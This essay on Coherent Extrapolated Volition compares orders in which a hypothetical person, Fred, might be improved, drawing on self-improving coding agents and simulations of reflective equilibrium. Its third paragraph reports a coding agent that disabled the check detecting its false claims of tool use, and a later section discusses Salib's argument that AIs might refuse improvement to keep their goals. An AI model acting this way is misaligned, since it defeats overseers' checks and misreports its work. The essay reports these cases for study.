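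Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple coding agent, consisting of a fixed language model and Python code for using it. The agent examined logs of its failures, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The system then tested the new version on programming problems. It kept every version that could still edit code, including those that scored worse than their parents. Any of these could be chosen as the parent of a later version, but those with high scores or few offspring were more likely to be chosen.

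After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems it was given from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language models in these runs are now badly out of date, so the size of the gains matters less than their cause. When the original agent made all the changes, instead of improved agents making later ones, progress soon tapered off. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected changes that led to it. A person who must approve each small change to himself might miss a good outcome for the same reason.

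In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the language model, which sometimes reported using tools it had not used. One version scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the fault. Another still had the fault but got a perfect score after only two changes, because it had altered the program so that the check no longer detected the fault. Anyone choosing by score would have picked the wrong version. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that such cheating was more common when the code was not hidden.

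Most later systems keep the test but use its results differently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates a version by the success of all its descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). In the 2025 system, people had written a fixed procedure for deciding what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) went further by making that procedure editable too. A hyperagent can rewrite it along with everything else in its program, but not the tests or, in the main experiments, the method of choosing parents.

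On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, a gain similar to the earlier system's. At predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, they improved from 0 to 71 per cent, though they started at 0 only because the first version gave its answers in the wrong format. When the improver was kept fixed, the typical score on that task stayed at 0.

One of their experiments bears on whether it helps to become a better improver first. The researchers took hyperagents that had practised on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and set them to produce a program for grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The part of each hyperagent that makes improvements was fixed during this test. After 50 rounds, the practised improvers raised the score from 0 to 63 per cent, while an unpractised one typically made no improvement. Carrying over only the improving part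 gave 62 per cent, and carrying over only the part that did the earlier tasks gave 10 per cent.

When the improvers could keep changing for 200 rounds, however, the practised ones reached 64 per cent and the unpractised ones 61 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Starting with a better improver therefore had no clear effect on the final score when the improver could be improved later, although it had a large effect when the improver was fixed. But all the runs were aimed at the same test, which had correct answers.

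Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate, meaning a test that accepts or rejects changes, can accept every real improvement and nothing else. For any such gate, there is a program that consults the gate about itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Making the gate random or secret doesn't remove the problem. A gate that requires proof can avoid accepting bad changes, but it must miss infinitely many good ones. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person.

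Their other result doesn't depend on such trickery. Suppose an agent can solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, its score has risen at every step, from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks it can do has fallen from ten to five. The researchers recommend occasionally testing again with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

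An AI that improved Fred's reasoning by testing him on short puzzles could make the same mistake. He might get quicker at spotting fallacies but lose the patience to think about a hard question for a month. Each change would pass the puzzle tests, but his wishes for the distant future would get worse.

### Why an agent might decline to improve

These coding agents modify themselves because people set them to do it. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI with goals of its own might refuse, for the same reason that people fear very capable AI: a more capable successor could pursue goals that conflict with its own. Giving the successor the same official objective wouldn't be enough to prevent this. Suppose that training to make paper clips has left an AI caring about bending metal. A successor trained on the same objective might discover that casting is more efficient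 and come to care about casting instead, which the first AI would regard as a disaster.

Salib's conclusion depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and preserving its goals when it does. If it recognises the risk first, it waits until it can preserve its goals. If it learns to preserve its goals first, it improves itself as soon as it can. Of the six possible orders, Salib thinks the most likely is recognising the risk, then self-improvement, then preserving goals, since the later abilities seem to include the earlier ones and are harder. He therefore predicted that progress would stall at about the human level, at least if the AIs had any influence over the decision. Progress had not stalled by late 2026, but people were still deciding whether to build the next model, so this doesn't test his claim about what AIs would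 choose.

A far-sighted Fred might refuse improvement for the same reason. The better he understood how much a wiser Fred might differ from him, the more he might want to stay the same. An AI that gave him foresight early and then respected his refusal would leave him with his hatred of Steve. But Salib's argument is weaker for Fred, because it assumes an agent that wants to keep its goals, and Fred wishes he could lose some of his.

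### From agents to Fred

That wish also limits how far the theorem about realistic agents applies to him. The theorem assumes a single utility function, but Fred has a hatred, a principle that condemns acting on it, and a wish to be rid of it. Suppose he gives 5 points to killing Steve and 4 to being free of hatred, and can't have both. A realistic Fred would keep the hatred and protect it from anyone who tried to remove it. If the points were the other way round, he would get rid of it and make sure it never came back. He would therefore protect whichever wish had more points when the process started, but CEV was supposed to determine which should have more.

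The finding that small errors grow applies better to Fred, with some adjustments. People choose imperfectly and discount the future, so Fred might well approve a change whose harm would appear only after many years. But unlike the agents in that model, he would have an AI to help him. The AI makes the changes to a model of Fred, so it can keep a copy of the earlier Fred, show him what the later one does, and undo the changes. The worst case matters more if a mistaken change can't be undone this way, as with the permanent change of character that Fred considered earlier.

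These results apply more directly to the initial dynamic than to Fred, because the dynamic is a program that Yudkowsky expected to improve itself before rewriting itself entirely, and it would have to approve its own replacement. If it tested replacements by a score, it could drift as the agent with ten tasks did. If it judged them by its present standards, it could preserve mistakes in those standards, including one about which improvement Fred should get first.

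Tests of coding ability are least informative about changes of character. Among the hyperagent experiments, the task closest to a question of value was predicting which papers a conference would accept, and the researchers scored those predictions by whether they matched human reviewers' decisions. An AI could test changes to Fred's character in the same way, by asking whether people today approve of the result. But it would then tend to reject any Fred who had outgrown a common prejudice, which is also the weakness of Yudkowsky's Last Judge.

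## Candidate orders of improvement, and whether they end in the same place

An AI could improve Fred in a huge number of sequences, because intelligence is not a single quantity. It could improve his memory before his arithmetic, or his imagination before either. The order in which he learns things, and the feelings he attaches to them, could also affect how he turns out. A common objection to CEV is that an AI that tried every sequence would end up with Freds who agreed about almost nothing. How serious this objection is depends on whether later improvements can correct earlier mistakes.

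Five orders seem worth comparing. The AI could begin with knowledge, with rationality, or with the changes Fred chooses to make to his own character. It could alternate small steps of all three kinds and ask each version of Fred to approve the next. Or it could run several orders on separate copies of Fred, then compare the results or let the copies vote.

### Twenty reports about the people across the river

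Suppose a rival group lives across the river from Fred's people, and twenty travellers report independently on whether it is dangerous. Each report has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Twelve travellers call the group harmless and eight call it dangerous. For a fair reader who starts undecided, each "harmless" report multiplies the odds that the group is harmless by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each "dangerous" report divides them by 1.5. The final odds are 1.5¹²⁻⁸, or about 5 to 1, so the fair reader is about 84 per cent confident that the group is harmless.

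Fred starts undecided too, but he dislikes the group and misreads a third of the reports that favour it. He therefore counts eight reports of "harmless" and twelve of "dangerous", and ends up about 84 per cent confident that the group is dangerous. He is just as sure as the fair reader, so no one could tell from his confidence that he had misread the reports.

If the AI now corrects his reasoning, the effect depends on what he has kept.

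| What Fred still has | His confidence that the group is harmless |
|---|---|
| All twenty reports, which he re-reads | 84% |
| Only his own tally, plus the news that he misread a third of the favourable reports | 70% |
| Only his conclusion | 16%, until he hears something new |

Fred does surprisingly well in the middle row. Given his bias, he would read 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 60 per cent of the reports from a harmless group as reports of danger, and 73 per cent of those from a dangerous group. He counted twelve in twenty, which is exactly what he should expect if the group is harmless. In the bottom row he needs new evidence. If the group is harmless, he will need about twenty more reports on average to become undecided and about forty to catch up with the fair reader. An AI that plans to give Fred knowledge before it improves his reasoning should keep the original evidence, because re-reading it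 would undo nearly all the effect of the early mistake.

A change of character may not be so easy to repair. Suppose Fred feels some sympathy for the group, in spite of his dislike, and is deciding whether to share food with it in a hard winter. Sharing costs him 2, and another 12 if the group is dangerous. His sympathy makes the group's survival worth 6 to him. With these invented numbers, sharing is worth about this much to him:

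| | 84% sure the group is dangerous | 84% sure it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| With sympathy | 6 − 2 − 10 = −6 | 6 − 2 − 2 = 2 |
| Without sympathy | −2 − 10 = −12 | −2 − 2 = −4 |

While Fred believes the group is dangerous, he keeps his food whether or not he feels sympathy. He might decide that sympathy is a weakness that could get his family killed, and ask the AI to remove it. Removing it would not change his decision about the food, so anyone who checked only that decision would find no harm. The harm appears later, when the AI has corrected his reasoning and he re-reads the reports, because he would then share his food if he still felt sympathy. He also has no reason to ask for his sympathy back, since it would make him give food away at what he now counts as a loss of 4.

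A change is irreversible in practice if it also removes the wish to reverse it. Even if the AI had kept a copy of the earlier Fred, it would need some reason to side with him against the later Fred.

### Knowledge, rationality or character first

In the example, Fred gets the reports, his reasoning improves, and he reconsiders his character. These three steps can happen in six orders. Suppose that when his reasoning improves, he re-reads any reports he already has, and that he gives up his sympathy only if he is more than 70 per cent confident that the group is dangerous.

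| Sequence | Confidence in danger when he reconsiders his character | Sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, reasoning, character | 16% | Kept |
| Reasoning, reports, character | 16% | Kept |
| Reports, character, reasoning | 84% | Lost |
| Reasoning, character, reports | 50% | Kept |
| Character, reports, reasoning | 50% | Kept |
| Character, reasoning, reports | 50% | Kept |

All six Freds end up 84 per cent confident that the group is harmless. They reach that figure whether the reports or the better reasoning comes first, so the order of these reversible steps matters much less than the timing of the irreversible one. Fred loses his sympathy only in the sequence where he reconsiders it after the reports have misled him but before he can see that they have.

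Starting with knowledge works here because Fred can go back to the evidence and is willing to. This order also requires that learning the facts doesn't change him in ways that rereading can't undo, which Sobel and Rosati doubted for facts about what other lives are like. The AI could test for bias by giving a second copy of Fred the same twenty reports, changed to describe a group he has no feelings about. That copy would end up 84 per cent confident that the group was harmless. Since both copies started undecided and read equally reliable reports, the difference between their conclusions would have to come from how Fred reads.

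Starting with rationality avoids the mistake, but it requires the AI to know which of Fred's habits are errors. If it mistook his sympathy for a bias and removed it, it would be changing his character. A sign of this would be that he wanted different things but his predictions had not improved.

That test would miss some failures. Fred may become excellent at weighing reports and still never consider that the group might be dangerous only in years of famine. An AI that improves Fred's rationality first should therefore expect to return to it after he has learned more.

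Starting with character demands the most of Fred's judgement. A formal argument supports reflecting on one's values. *Value of information* theorems like Good's cover learning about the world, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves a parallel result for learning about one's own values. It treats a person's options and utilities as provisional hypotheses and shows that refining them at reasonable cost is beneficial in expectation. Refining them can also resolve dilemmas between values that have no common measure, without inventing one.

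But the theorem is about a rational agent, so it gives little support to asking Fred to change his values before he can reason well. Learning about a value also differs from removing it. If Fred reflects and discovers that he cares about the children across the river more than he had realised, he can use this in his next decision, whereas removing the feeling would leave him with less to learn from.

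To find out whether an early change of character was a mistake, the AI would need a control, such as a copy of Fred with his original character. It could give this copy and the altered one the same facts and training in reasoning, then ask the unaltered copy whether he would choose the change.

Some changes of character may still have to come early. If Fred is terrified of the rival group, he may be unable to finish reading reports about it. The AI could calm him while he reads, then let the calm wear off like an anaesthetic. After reading the reports, he could decide whether he wanted to be calmer permanently.

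### Small steps that each version of Fred approves

The AI could also alternate between kinds of improvement in small steps. It would give Fred a little information, improve his reasoning a little, ask him what he would like to change, and repeat. Yudkowsky's rounds about wisdom have roughly this form. The procedure depends on each version of Fred being able to judge the next, which is more plausible if the two are similar.

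The best-studied procedure of this kind aims at reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person has adjusted their principles and particular judgements to fit each other. Nelson Goodman described the idea for rules of inference, and John Rawls made it famous in political philosophy. A LessWrong comment, *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, raises the possibility that a person could reach different equilibria depending on the order in which they consider arguments. They might also have no equilibrium, and keep moving from one set of conclusions to another indefinitely.

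Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer model. The model has a fixed list of sentences and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. An agent's commitments are the sentences it accepts, and its theory is a set of principles from the same list. A score measures how good a combination of commitments *C* and theory *T* is:

*Z* = *α*₁ × account(*C*, *T*) + *α*₂ × systematicity(*T*) + *α*₃ × faithfulness(*C*)

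Account is high if the theory implies the commitments and little else. Systematicity is high if a few principles imply a lot, and faithfulness is high if the agent has kept its original commitments. The weights on these three measures add up to 1. The agent picks the theory that scores best with its present commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats this until neither changes. The process always stops, because there are finitely many combinations and the score never falls.

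One of their examples has two best answers. Principle 1 implies judgements 3, 4 and 5 and contradicts judgement 6. Principle 2 implies judgements 5, 6 and 7 and contradicts judgement 4. Suppose Fred starts by accepting all five judgements. Each principle explains three and contradicts one, so nothing favours either, and a random choice decides which he adopts. The two possible outcomes share only judgement 5. If Fred adopts principle 2, he also drops judgement 3, although the principle doesn't contradict it. Keeping it would make his theory more complicated or leave the judgement unexplained, and this run gave simplicity a weight of 0.55 and faithfulness only 0.1.

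Beisbart and colleagues also ran the model from 500 random sets of commitments. The process reached a best-scoring combination 95 per cent of the time and stopped short of one in the remaining runs. Later simulations with the same model used 26,000 starting points, two for each of 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences. They focused on full equilibria, which are best-scoring combinations in which the theory implies every commitment and nothing else.

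| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Starting points with a full equilibrium that led to only one | 77% |
| Pairs of starting points, each leading to only one, that led to the same one | 27% |
| Pairs whose commitments were compatible at the start | 7% |
| Pairs whose commitments were compatible at the end | 31% |

Reflection therefore brought agents closer together, but usually not to the same equilibrium. In almost a quarter of the cases in the first row, one starting point led to more than one equilibrium, depending on how the agent broke ties. Further simulations tried every possible starting point for 30 sets of arguments. Typically, about 870 starting points led to only 22 equilibria. But in every set of arguments, each sentence appeared in at least one equilibrium and its opposite in another. An AI that asked all these agents a yes-or-no question about any of those sentences would therefore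 get both answers.

Real people might agree more than the simulated agents did, because they share a biology and often a culture, while the agents started from random commitments. But they might also agree less, because a person has far more than seven beliefs about any serious moral question, which leaves more room for ties. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the original model and three variants. The results depended so much on the weights and the number of sentences that no general verdict was possible. Agents that changed only one sentence at a time, as a cautious person might, reached the best state less often as the number of sentences grew.

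In those models, agents can see all the relevant sentences from the beginning. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) instead gave agents one case at a time, which makes order matter more. Each agent has a rule consisting of a typical case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition about a new case conflicts with the rule, the agent can change the typical case, change the limit, ignore the intuition or come back to the case later.

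To see how this can divide people, suppose Fred's typical candidate for a share of his food is a neighbour who is hungry and honest but has never shared with him. He accepts anyone who differs in at most one of these four respects. He then meets a hungry, honest stranger who has shared with him. The stranger differs in two respects, but Fred feels sure that he should help. He can make his rule fit by changing the typical case in either of two ways:

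- If the typical case becomes a hungry, honest neighbour who has shared with him, Fred will also help an honest neighbour who has shared but isn't hungry.
- If the typical case becomes a hungry, honest stranger who has never shared with him, Fred will also help a hungry, dishonest stranger who has never shared.

Each new rule covers five kinds of people, but the rules have only two kinds in common. Both changes solve Fred's immediate problem, and the method gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

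In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations, groups of ten agents that started with different rules reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. Agents that started with the same rule still diverged, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each intuition could force another choice. They diverged further when they considered the cases in different orders. They did well at reaching a shared equilibrium only when they also had the same habits for resolving conflicts, view of which features mattered most, number of intuitions and order of cases.

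Part of this order-dependence probably arises because agents in these simulations can never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this simplification to guarantee that every agent would reach an equilibrium. If Fred could reconsider the stranger after meeting twenty more people, his early choice might matter less, as with the twenty reports, but he might also keep changing his mind without settling. The agents also never talk to one another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who shared their rules and judgements would agree sooner.

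None of these simulated agents learns new facts about the world or gets better at reasoning, so the simulations don't show whether knowledge or rationality should come first. They do show how the outcome of mutual adjustment can depend on the path taken.

### Mistakes that survive reflection

Agreement between Fred's principles and judgements would be more valuable if it tended to make them true, and some evidence suggests that it can. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats reflective equilibrium as a process of making a language model's outputs fit together, and connects this with greater accuracy and truthfulness in theory and experiments. This makes sense if the model starts out mostly right, since an isolated error will then tend to clash with the rest.

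The same process could strengthen an error that fits with the rest of a person's reasoning. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett made this objection in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980) to Goodman, who held that rules of inference and particular inferences justify each other when they agree. Their example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a number becomes more likely to come up in a fair game the longer it has failed to. Many gamblers bet this way, and would probably endorse the rule if asked. The 1874 edition of Henry Coppée's logic textbook even taught that the chances of throwing a face of a die that has not come up grow "stronger and stronger". His rule and his inferences agreed, so by Goodman's test both were justified.

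Another of their examples uses these figures for a medical treatment:

| | Cured | Not cured |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 |
| Not treated | 287 | 41 |

Exactly 87.5 per cent of each group recovered, so the figures are no evidence that the treatment works. Many people conclude that it does because most of the treated patients got better. When asked for their reasoning, they are willing to endorse a general rule that contains the same mistake.

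A defender of Goodman can reply that these people are not in a stable equilibrium, since a teacher could show them that the rule conflicts with other things they believe. Stich and Nisbett agree that this often works, but it depends on something from outside, such as a teacher, a disagreement or a surprising result. If Fred only reflects on the gambler's fallacy, he may find that it matches his intuitions perfectly, whereas he will see it fail if he rolls a die a thousand times and records what happens after each long run without a six.

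This is a good reason for mixing facts and reasoning in the small steps. It also shows how the procedure can fail unnoticed, because if Fred's mistakes are consistent, he will approve each step and report no conflict. Stich and Nisbett suggest repairing Goodman's account by letting experts help decide which inferences are justified. That would help Fred with dice, but it could make things worse if his people regard the oldest man in the camp as the expert on everything. Stich later rejected reflective equilibrium altogether as a way to decide which system of reasoning is best.

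Small steps can also add up to a change Fred would refuse if it were offered all at once. If he would refuse to give up half his sympathy but doesn't mind losing a tenth of whatever he has left, he will have 12 per cent of it after twenty steps. The AI could detect this by showing the final Fred to the original Fred, and the original's horror would be a reason to re-examine the intermediate steps.

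### A process that judges its own stopping point

In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Armstrong argues that several problems in AI safety have this structure, including CEV and reflective equilibrium. The process stops when someone with the resulting values would no longer want to change them. That condition doesn't refer to the person's starting values, so a horrible result can satisfy it as well as a good one.

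Errors along the way also make the process likely to stop too early. It tends to continue after an error that adds an inconsistency, but it can end after one that removes a value. Armstrong's example is someone trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom, which is difficult but becomes much easier if the person drops one of the two values. The remaining values are then consistent, and nothing is left to bring the missing one back. Fred's lost sympathy and the discarded judgement 3 are smaller cases of this.

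Armstrong lists four kinds of remedy:

- **Make fewer errors during the extrapolation.** The AI could check each of Fred's inferences, though it would need to recognise the errors.
- **Settle most of the answer in advance.** *Position* would do this for part of the answer by fixing honesty and lawfulness as constraints. An AI that followed CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approved of some kindly deception, whereas these constraints would forbid it.
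- **Stay close to the starting point.** This would protect Fred's sympathy, but it would also protect his prejudices.
- **Learn what bad end points look like and avoid them.** The difficulty is to describe a bad end point without already knowing the good one.

A reader of the post suggested one such description, that Fred's morality should never become less complex as he resolves its inconsistencies. Armstrong had earlier proposed something similar, that the final values should be about as complex as human values. Fred's loss of sympathy would have violated this rule. But another reader pointed out that someone with separate moral rules for their own race and everyone else would simplify their morality by dropping the distinction. The rule is therefore better used as a warning than as a prohibition. If Fred's values suddenly become simpler, the AI should find out what he dropped and why.

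Other readers doubted that values should reach an end point. Societies' values have always changed with their circumstances, so it might be wiser to ask what kind of process people want. *Positive Alignment* similarly focuses on how people fare throughout the development and use of AI systems. On this view, continued change in Fred's values would not prove failure, though the AI would still have to decide when it knew enough to act.

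An AI that distrusts Fred's stopping point might look for a higher standard. It could ask which rule should choose between two orders of improvement, then which rule should choose between such rules, and so on without end. This kind of regress sometimes settles by itself. Suppose two rules give an option scores of 0 and 10. At the next level, one rule takes the midpoint between these scores, and a more cautious rule goes only a quarter of the way up from the lower one. Their scores are 5 and 2.5. If the same two approaches compete at every level, the results are:

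| Level | Lower score | Higher score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.125 | 3.75 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 3.28 | 3.44 | 0.16 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both scores approach 3⅓. In general, the regress converges if every level produces scores that lie between those of the level below and reduces the gap by at least some fixed proportion. If one rule at each level always gave the lower score and the other always gave the higher one, the gap would stay at 10. The scores must also measure how much better one option is than another, because a ranking alone has no midpoint.

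So an AI can still reach an answer even if the questions about standards are endless. But Armstrong's worry remains, because the answer depends on which rules are used. If the cautious rule had gone three-quarters of the way up instead of a quarter, the regress would still have settled, but the scores would have approached 6⅔. The arithmetic doesn't show which result is better.

### Several orders in parallel

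Running several orders at once lets the AI measure how much the outcome depends on the order, even before anyone votes. In the six sequences above, all the Freds agree that the people across the river are probably harmless, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the order. They disagree about sympathy, so the AI should examine that step.

This works only if the orders don't all share the same fault. If the AI didn't correct Fred's dislike or his misreading in any of the orders, all six Freds would agree that the group was dangerous. The AI could add copies that started from a point in Fred's life before he learned to dislike the group, as in the parliament of simulated Freds.

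The parliament's decisions can depend heavily on who has a seat. If the six Freds voted on whether the real Fred should keep his sympathy, and each voted for the condition he had ended up in, sympathy would win by five votes to one. Suppose instead that old stories had made Fred 75 per cent confident from the start that the group was dangerous, and that better reasoning alone would not change this. He would then give up his sympathy in every sequence except the two that put character last. The vote would be four to two against sympathy, even though all six Freds would still end up 63 per cent confident that the group was harmless. The programmers could reverse this result by giving more seats to sequences that put character last.

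An AI could test for this weakness by adding and removing sequences and checking whether the decision changed. If the decision changed, the vote would mostly reflect which sequences the programmers had chosen to include. The programmers could then count only the sequences they had independent reasons to trust, but they would need an argument about which orders are better, and the parliament was supposed to make that argument unnecessary.

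Bargaining may do better than a simple vote. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* shows that when two parties refine their values before negotiating, they can reach agreements that leave both better off than they could have been otherwise, and some conflicts that looked zero-sum are no longer so. A sympathetic Fred and an unsympathetic one might agree to give the group food in exchange for fishing rights. The result assumes that reflection takes almost no time or resources, which may be nearly true for an AI running fast simulations.

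They can't compromise so easily on whether to remove the real Fred's sympathy. But the parliament could decide reversible questions by a simple majority and require a near-unanimous vote for changes that Fred would not later want to undo. With a four-to-two vote, he would keep his sympathy for now, and the AI could look for more reports about the people across the river.
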